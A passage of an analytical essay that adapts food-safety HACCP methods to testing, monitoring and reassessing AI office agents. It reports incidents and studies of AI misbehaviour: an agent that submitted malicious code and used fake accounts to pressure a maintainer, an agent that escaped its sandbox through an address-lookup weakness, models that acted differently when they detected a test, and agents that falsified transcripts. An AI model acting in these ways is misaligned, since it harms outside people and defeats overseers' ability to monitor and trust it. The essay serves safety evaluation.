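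This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation. But a factor of ten is a full decimal reduction, so the forecast could help a company decide whether to worry, though it could not prove that the company had met a strict limit. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging complete answers.

In hazard analysis, p could be the chance that the model leaves out a planted hazard. Testers would run the analysis 100 times on each of 1,000 tasks. A hazard missing from three of the 100 runs would count as a near miss, even if the first run had found it. Jones and colleagues did not try this, but it would give more information from the same tasks than a single pass or fail result for each.

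The forecast assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. Even if they do, the test may contain no examples of a rare kind of question. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred.

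They then tested the forecast on real users' prompts labeled "toxic", measuring the chance that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

A better formula can't solve this if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. This is promising for developers, but a company that rents a model usually can't retrain it this way. Testers of an office agent should look for unusual situations such as lawsuits, because they will learn little about these from a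 thousand calendar requests.

Rare answers to a known question are easier to study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which testers collect answers from a deliberately unsafe model and correct for how much less likely the real model is to give them. For example, if half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the real model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

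The paper reports estimating rates this low from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling would need. Testers who collected 500 answers from the real model would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful. The method still requires someone to think of the question to test.

Testers also need a fair way to compare these methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. That would suit hazard analysis, where a missed hazard may do more harm, such as losing a client, than a false alarm that wastes a minute.

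### Incidents the model cannot have read about

Real incidents include hazards that no tester would have thought to plant. The incidents have to be recent, because older ones may be in the model's training data.

One candidate is an incident at AISI itself, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

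To use this as a test, the company needs a model that has no web access and whose training data ends before July 2026. The model gets a description of the set-up and lists the hazards. "The agent may tamper with outside software to reach its target" would be a good answer. The graders should agree beforehand on what counts as a success, because an answer like "The agent may exceed its scope" is true of almost any agent.

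Hindsight can make this test too easy. Someone who knows what went wrong may make the internet connection more prominent in the description than it was at the time. It is better to use documents from before the incident, such as the original test plan, and to include similar projects in which nothing went wrong. There will also be few suitable incidents. A model that anticipated 16 out of 20 would score 80%, but its true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

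Incident reports can also help a company estimate how much its list of hazards leaves out. Suppose it has 500 reports, sorted by type of hazard, and 30 types appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new type:

30/500 = 0.06, or about 6%

If someone removed each of the 500 reports in turn and looked for its type among the other 499, 30 reports would have no match. The next report should therefore be of a new type about 6% of the time. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many types exist, but it does depend on how finely the company sorts the reports. If the company counted misdirected emails, chat messages and shared files as three types instead of one, more types would appear only once.

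The estimate also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the first 500. This assumption rarely holds for long with an agent, because its model and tools keep changing.

Even successful safety work changes the share of incidents that are of new types. Of the next 100 incidents, about 94 would be of known types and six of new ones. If the company then prevented 90% of the incidents of known types, about nine of them would remain, along with the six of new types. New types would make up 39% of the incidents instead of 6%, although the agent had become much safer.

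### Comparing independent analyses

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking what share of a second catch has marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many hazards two separate analyses have both missed.

Suppose people find 40 hazards in a set of tasks, a model finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The model has found 25 of the people's 40, or 62.5%. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 50 hazards are 62.5% of the total:

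N = 40 × 50 / 25 = 80

Together the lists contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different hazards, so about 15 of the estimated 80 remain unfound. Because of chance alone, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 92, which would leave between 2 and 27 unfound.

The estimate also depends on which entries the reviewer counts as matches. "Email to the wrong client" and "disclosure of confidential prices" may or may not be the same hazard. If a stricter reviewer accepted only 20 matches, the estimated total would rise to 100 and the number still unfound would double to 30. False entries can also inflate the estimate. If ten of the hazards that only the model listed are not real, the original total falls to 64 and the number unfound to nine.

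Shared blind spots do more damage because they can't be detected from the lists. The formula assumes that a hazard the people missed is no harder for the model to find than any other, but some hazards are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. The people and the model each find 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Within each type, whether the people find a hazard is independent of whether the model does.

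| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by people | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by the model | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 18 | 66 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Since the two lists contain 66 hazards, the company would estimate that it had missed about eight, but it has actually missed 34. If there were another 1,000 hazards that could never appear on either list, the estimate would still be 74.

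People and models are likely to share blind spots because models learn from what people have written, and two models probably share even more. The company should therefore usually treat the estimated total as a minimum. But if the two analyses specialise, with accountants finding mostly payment hazards and the model finding mostly leaks, their lists will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high. Estimating each kind of hazard separately reduces this problem.

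Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that had a blind spot. In 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

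The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The capture-recapture formula would estimate 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total, leaving none to find. That would be too optimistic, because the people who designed the second scan already knew about all four. The sample is also so small that a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The wider search is evidence that there are few others, but mostly because it covered so many more transcripts. Rereading the original 141,000 transcripts could not have revealed the fourth incident, so independent analyses should use different sources of information as well as different analysts.

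### Trials of whether the analysis reduces harm

The direct way to test whether an automated hazard analysis reduces harm is a randomised trial. A program randomly assigns half of the incoming tasks to an agent with the per-task analysis and half to the same agent without it, and people who don't know which tasks had the analysis count the harmful results. Checking whether the list of hazards is complete isn't enough, because a complete list is useless if the agent ignores it, and an incomplete one might still prevent most of the harm.

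Both groups should keep the company's usual payment caps and approvals. Both should also get general safety instructions, because Tang and colleagues found that instructions alone helped a great deal, and otherwise the company would credit the analysis with their effect. The company also needs to count completed tasks, since an analysis that stopped the agent from doing anything would prevent all harm.

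The trial is difficult because it needs many tasks. If 1% of tasks cause some harm and the analysis cuts this to 0.5%, the trial needs about 4,700 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agent that does 300 tasks a day would finish in about a month. If the analysis instead cuts harm from 1 task in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the trial needs about 940,000 tasks in total, which would take the same agent more than eight years.

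A company could therefore measure the effect on misdirected emails, but probably not on the loss of evidence in a lawsuit. It could get more data by counting harmful actions that the agent attempted but a fixed limit blocked, though these may not be typical of the ones that get through. Or it could run the trial in a simulated office, where testers can choose how often lawsuits occur and no one is harmed.

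### When the agent thinks the trial is a test

A simulated trial is informative only if the agent behaves in it as it would in real use. AISI investigated this after the July incident by replaying the original test in simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were in a test. They may have improved, or they may have attacked less because they detected the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

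Suppose a hypothetical agent says it is in a test in 70% of simulated runs, and does harm in 1% of those runs and 10% of the others. The measured harm rate would be 3.7% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%), but the true rate could be 10% if real work never looked like a test. Dropping the runs in which the agent mentions a test would not fully correct this underestimate, because an agent may suspect a test without saying so.

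The opposite mistake is to dismiss harmful behaviour because the agent thought the people it harmed weren't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the replays, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. AISI also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

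Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This seems right, since an agent could harm a real client it mistakes for a simulated one.

The investigation also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other developers. None of the first four tests would detect this mismatch between a model's answers and its actions.

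Making a simulation convincing is hard. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment in which researchers put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An office agent in a simulation might notice that its clients never reply or that every file has the same creation date.

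A company can make its trial more realistic by copying real folders, replaying old tasks and having employees answer the agent's emails. It can also run the same tasks at several levels of realism. If the agent does more harm in the more realistic trials, the results from the less realistic ones were too favourable, and those from the most realistic one may be as well.

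## Checking the plan in use and revising it when the agent changes

A plan that passed every test before production can still fail in use. Thermometers drift, workers skip readings, and a new supplier's beef may carry more bacteria than the old one's. Food plants use verification, the sixth HACCP principle, to find such problems.

"Verification" also has narrower meanings. In its training for inspectors, FSIS (2020), the US agency that inspects meat plants, uses the word for a plant's continuing checks that people follow the plan, and for the inspectors' own checks that the plant obeys the law.

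### Routine checks

NACMCF gives a sample schedule for a food plant, and most of it would work for the general office agent. The right-hand column is only illustrative.

| What to check | Food plant | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether monitoring follows the plan | Once a shift | Every day, a program confirms that each payment on the bank statement also appears in the log of checks |
| Records of monitoring and corrective actions | Monthly | Every month, someone reads a sample of allowed, blocked and approved actions |
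| The whole system | Yearly | Yearly, and after any major change |
| Validation | Before use, then after a significant change or a system failure | The same |

The daily comparison with the bank statement would reveal a payment that bypassed the control point, such as a direct debit. NACMCF wants the yearly review done by an unbiased person, who may work for the company but did not write the plan and does not run it. This person examines the hazard analysis as well as the records, and checks the flow diagrams on site.

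Instruments need calibration. A thermometer that reads 3°F too high shows 155°F when the patties are at 152°F. If bacteria take twice as long to die at 152°F, a treatment meant to be 5D is only 2.5D, and the plant's records show no problem.

Countable limits are easy to calibrate. A tester submits a payment of $5,001 to a dummy account and confirms that the program holds it. For a judged limit, the company could run the same 200 known harmful actions through the classifier every week. If the classifier normally catches 180, chance alone would usually give a result between 172 and 188. A result of 164 means something has changed, perhaps because the developer has updated the model. A matching set of harmless actions would show whether false alarms have increased.

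The people who approve actions need a similar check, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. A company could add a few fake requests to its approval queue each month and count how many its employees refuse.

The US meat and poultry rule in eCFR requires monitoring records to contain "the actual values and observations", so a tick in a box isn't enough. An agent's log should likewise give the amount, the recipient and the classifier's score. A run of scores at 0.68, just below a limit of 0.7, is a warning that reviewers would miss if the log recorded only "passed". The program that runs the tools should write this log, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of some of their transcripts.

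### Reassessing the plan itself

Routine checks compare what happens with what the plan requires, so they can't show that the plan is wrong. That takes a reassessment. The US meat and poultry rule on this, 9 CFR 417.4, is short enough to copy. According to eCFR's *Validation, Verification, Reassessment*, a plant must reassess its plan at least once a year, and also whenever a change could affect the hazard analysis. The rule gives examples of such changes:

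- raw materials or where they come from
- the product's formulation
- slaughter or processing methods
- production volume
- personnel
- packaging
- distribution
- the intended use or consumers.

Someone with HACCP training must reassess the plan. If the plan is inadequate, the plant must modify it immediately. The plant must also record why it changed the plan or left it alone, except when a yearly reassessment finds that no change is needed. A plant that has no HACCP plan because it found no likely hazards must still reassess that conclusion when something changes.

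NACMCF adds another trigger, an unexplained system failure, which is different from an ordinary deviation. If the invoice agent tries to exceed a payment limit and the program holds the payment, the plan has worked, and someone only has to follow the corrective action. The team should reopen the hazard analysis if a supplier loses money even though no limit was exceeded, because the plan has missed something.

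In 2002, Conagra recalled beef that had made people ill, even though every federally inspected meat plant had to have a HACCP plan by then. This happened partly because many companies had judged *E. coli* O157:H7 too unlikely to include in their plans. A plan based on that judgement requires no critical control point, limit or monitoring for the bacterium, so workers could follow it perfectly, with accurate thermometers and complete records, and still ship contaminated beef. Later that year, the US Department of Agriculture told beef plants to reassess their plans for this bacterium.

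### Whether HACCP has made food safer

The best estimate of a HACCP rule's effect comes from fruit juice. The FDA began work on a juice rule in 1997 after outbreaks of illness, according to Food Safety Magazine, and published the final version in January 2001. *Economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) uses records of outbreaks and illnesses from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

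Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change in a group it does not cover. In an invented example, if illnesses from juice fell by 550 a year and illnesses in the comparison group fell by 50, the rule's estimated effect would be the difference, a reduction of 500 a year. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better reporting. The data start in 1998, so they also exclude the outbreaks that led to the rule. Illnesses would probably have fallen after those outbreaks even without the rule.

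The comparison can't account for changes that affected only juice. In July 1998 the FDA finalised a separate requirement for warning labels on untreated juice (FDA, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)*, 2001). The labels may have led some people to avoid untreated juice and some producers to start treating it. The requirement came too early in the period to easily explain a sudden fall after 2001, but it could have contributed to a gradual one.

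The effect of HACCP is harder still to separate from that of pasteurisation. The juice rule required processors to cut the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold, the same 5D target as for *Salmonella* in patties. A food processors' association quoted by Just Food said this would clearly require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment. The association had wanted the FDA to require such treatment for all juice, which it thought would do more good than a HACCP requirement alone. The roughly 500 illnesses prevented each year are therefore good evidence for the rule as a whole, but heat treatment may account for much of the reduction.

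Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, whose author took part in the FDA's discussions of the juice rule, is much less favourable about the seafood rule. It argues that HACCP failed for seafood that people eat raw because no step could reduce or eliminate the contamination. Illnesses from oysters almost doubled by 2011 despite the rule. Without a comparison group, this rise can't show what would have happened if there had been no rule. Warmer seas, which help some of the bacteria involved to grow, or better reporting could have raised the numbers. But the argument about raw oysters doesn't depend on the figures, and it agrees with Sperber's complaint that many parts of the food chain have no definitive critical control point.

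The meat and poultry rule is difficult to evaluate because it introduced HACCP plans, limits on *Salmonella*, and routine testing for *E. coli* together. Any of them could have caused a fall in contamination. Changes in illness are even harder to trace to the rule. Before it took effect, the USDA Economic Research Service cited estimates that microbes in food made between 6 and 33 million Americans ill each year. With a range that wide, national totals could hardly reveal a fall of 20%. The agency calculated the rule's benefits by forecasting how much money fewer illnesses would save, so its figures are not evidence that illness actually fell.

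For agents, the juice result suggests requiring some strong controls outright. A company that makes its office agent wait for approval before every large payment may gain more from that one rule than from the rest of its hazard analysis. The analysis still helps identify where such rules are needed.

### Why the FDA went beyond critical control points

Since the 2011 food-safety law, most other foods the FDA regulates have come under the broader preventive-controls rule instead of HACCP. The rule covers allergens, sanitation and suppliers as well as critical control points, and it requires a recall plan for any food with a hazard that needs a preventive control.

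Many hazards arise away from the step that kills bacteria. Suppose cooked patties leave the oven at the right temperature and then touch a dirty conveyor belt. The oven's records would show no problem, but *Listeria*, which can grow in a refrigerator, might still reach the buyer. Cooking also doesn't remove peanut residue left by the previous product. A company that buys spices for a dish that won't be cooked depends on its supplier to make them safe.

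Ordinary HACCP leaves much of this to prerequisite programmes, which usually get less attention than the oven. Under the broader rule, cleaning the belt becomes a preventive control if it controls a significant hazard. The company then has to monitor the cleaning, correct failures and verify the results, as appropriate to the hazard.

This would change how the office agent's company treats some access reviews, which are otherwise a prerequisite programme. If removing access is the only thing that keeps one client's prices from reaching a competitor, the company should search the week's emails after a missed review.

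There is limited evidence that the broader model works better. FDA's *FSMA Final Rulemaking for Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis*, an impact analysis, estimates the cost of illnesses that "could potentially be prevented", which is again a forecast. The argument for the broader model rests mainly on cases that a critical control point can't cover. Agents present many such cases, including bad advice and gradual damage to customer records, so a plan built only on payment limits and email checks would leave serious gaps.

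### Changes that should reopen an agent's plan

Most of the changes in the meat rule have a counterpart for the office agent.

| Change in a meat plant | Change to the agent | What may no longer be true |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials or their source | A new model, or an update to the old one | Every measured error rate |
| Formulation | New standing instructions or a new kind of memory | How the agent interprets a request |
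| Processing methods | A new tool or permission | That every route to a harm passes a control point |
| Production volume | Many more tasks, or several agents working at once | That reviewers can keep up and agents work separately |
| Personnel | A new person approves the agent's actions | That approvals involve careful reading |
| Distribution | Messages go straight to clients instead of to an employee first | That someone can catch a mistake in time |
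| Intended use or consumers | Customers as well as employees can give instructions | Who may see which information |

A full reassessment after every change would take a lot of work, and people would soon stop reporting changes. Checking a new tool takes less. If the tool offers three kinds of action, asking STPA's four questions about each gives 12 questions to answer. If the agent already has twelve tools, the new one also creates 12 pairs to check, in addition to the 66 among the original twelve. The team then has to redraw the graph and test whether the control points still cut every route. A new permission can matter as much as a new tool. If someone gives network access to a previously isolated shell, the list of tools stays the same, but the graph gains arrows to almost every harm.

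A new model requires the most work because it can affect everything the agent does. The company should repeat its calibration tests. If the model that writes the hazard analyses has also changed, the company should repeat the planted-hazard tests of that model. The team should also reconsider hazards it left out because the old model wasn't capable enough to cause them, such as getting around a blocked website.

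When a company rents a model, the developer may change it without changing its name. The company should use a fixed version if the developer offers one, so that it can keep running the old version while the team assesses the new one. If no fixed version is available, the weekly calibration tests may be the only warning of a change.

A new kind of user is easy to overlook because the software doesn't need to change. Suppose the company lets customers ask the office agent about their orders. Text that used to come from trusted employees can now come from anyone with an account, and an answer that was safe to show a colleague may leak confidential information to a customer.

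### How long a yearly review stays current

The meat rule's yearly reassessment suits a process that changes slowly. AI models change much faster. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. After m months, the length has grown by a factor of

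2^(m/3.6)

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |

A company that reviews its plan once a year could therefore switch, between reviews, from a model that can do one-hour tasks to one that can do ten-hour tasks. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to do harm and more time to get around obstacles. A hazard analysis based on short tasks may not cover either problem.

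METR's tasks are mostly software work, so office skills may improve at a different rate, and an agent that can complete tasks ten times longer is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. The growth also describes the best models over time, while one company's agent improves in jumps when someone replaces its model, and its abilities hardly change if the company keeps the same fixed version all year. Reviewing the plan each time the model changes is therefore more useful than scheduling reviews more often.

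The company also needs to review the plan on a schedule, because attackers can use newer models to write better planted instructions even if the agent stays the same. Small changes to tools and permissions also add up, and people forget to report some of them. For an office agent, a full review every six months seems reasonable, with a short check every quarter for unreported changes.

AI developers already schedule some of this work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the topics those policies cover, with examples such as testing during training and before and after deployment. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework and committed to reviewing it at least once a year.

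The framework also has triggers much like those in the meat rule. For models covered by European Union law, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has good reason to believe its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. More training after the original run, riskier connections to the company's own systems, or a serious incident could each trigger an update. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, though people may keep using the older model after the new one is released.

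### OpenAI's reviews between stages

A company can also limit the damage from a new model by giving it more access in stages. In November 2026, OpenAI set out its stages: research, staff use, and public release. The most detailed description is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before each move to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

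| Move | Tests and safeguards |
|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it; replays of past coding sessions; filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| From staff use to release | More safety tests, including automated attacks; a published report of the results; outside testing of the most capable models; another look at alerts from the staff stage |

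During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Much of that isolation ends when staff start using the model, which can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computer systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. In HACCP terms, the model gains new tools, permissions and users all at once, so it needs a fresh assessment.

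OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use by staff, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, which shows that passing a review doesn't make a model safe to use. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests, as NACMCF asks after an unexplained failure.

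OpenAI responded similarly to an escape in September 2026. An agent in training used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers. Closing only the original gap would have corrected the deviation without improving the plan.

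Reviews like these can fail if the people who want to release a model also decide whether it is ready. OpenAI has an internal safety advisory group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which is some evidence that the committee uses its power.

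Outsiders now take part too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It resembles NACMCF's independent yearly review, and its value will depend on how much the assessors can see and whether they can publish unwelcome findings.

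An office could use smaller stages. A new model might spend a week only reading files and drafting answers, then a month working for employees, before it sends anything to clients. Each stage would produce records for the next review. Rare hazards such as lawsuits probably won't appear in five weeks, so the company should keep its fixed limits throughout.

### Where a HACCP plan fits in a safety case

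In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the most advanced models. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations.

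The British nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case must argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument must cover the system's whole life, from the start of development to decommissioning, and rest on a process that identifies hazards, assesses and controls the risks, and decides how much risk is acceptable.

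Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for advanced AI fall short. In many, the argument for release is that tests of the finished model found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They also object to claims that come with evidence but no argument. For example, a test in which an agent leaked no secrets doesn't by itself support the claim that the agent won't leak any. Someone has to explain why the test resembles real work and why the result should still hold next month.

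They warn that if AI developers take the name "safety case" but few of the methods, the success of safety cases in other industries gives no reason to trust the result. Likewise, the record of pasteurisation gives no reason to trust an agent's checklist that is merely called a HACCP plan.

A HACCP plan could supply much of a safety case for the office agent, but the company would have to add the rest.

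| Claim | What the HACCP plan supplies | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the serious hazards | The hazard analysis, with reasons for leaving hazards out | An argument that the list is complete enough for an agent that accepts any task |
| The controls reduce each hazard enough | Control points, limits and validation | A reason why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| The controls work every day | Records of monitoring, corrective actions and verification | Evidence that the agent can't alter the records |
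| The argument will remain true | Triggers for reassessment | A named person with authority to stop the agent |

The additions for the invoice agent are modest. For the office agent, completeness is the hardest claim to support, and the main evidence for it would be the tests of an automated hazard analysis. In an honest case, the company might claim only that it has controlled every known route to a few unacceptable losses, and then explain how it would detect and limit the others.

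A safety case can also state in advance what would make it invalid. OpenAI's governance framework already requires the company to record why it accepts a model's risks, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. The office agent's company could write that its case assumes a particular model version, twelve named tools, no network access from the shell, and instructions only from employees. A program could detect a change in any of these and limit the agent to read-only actions until someone has reassessed the plan.

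The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, but they share the worry about "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision already made. This can happen to HACCP plans too. A reviewer could test for it by asking when the plan last stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do.
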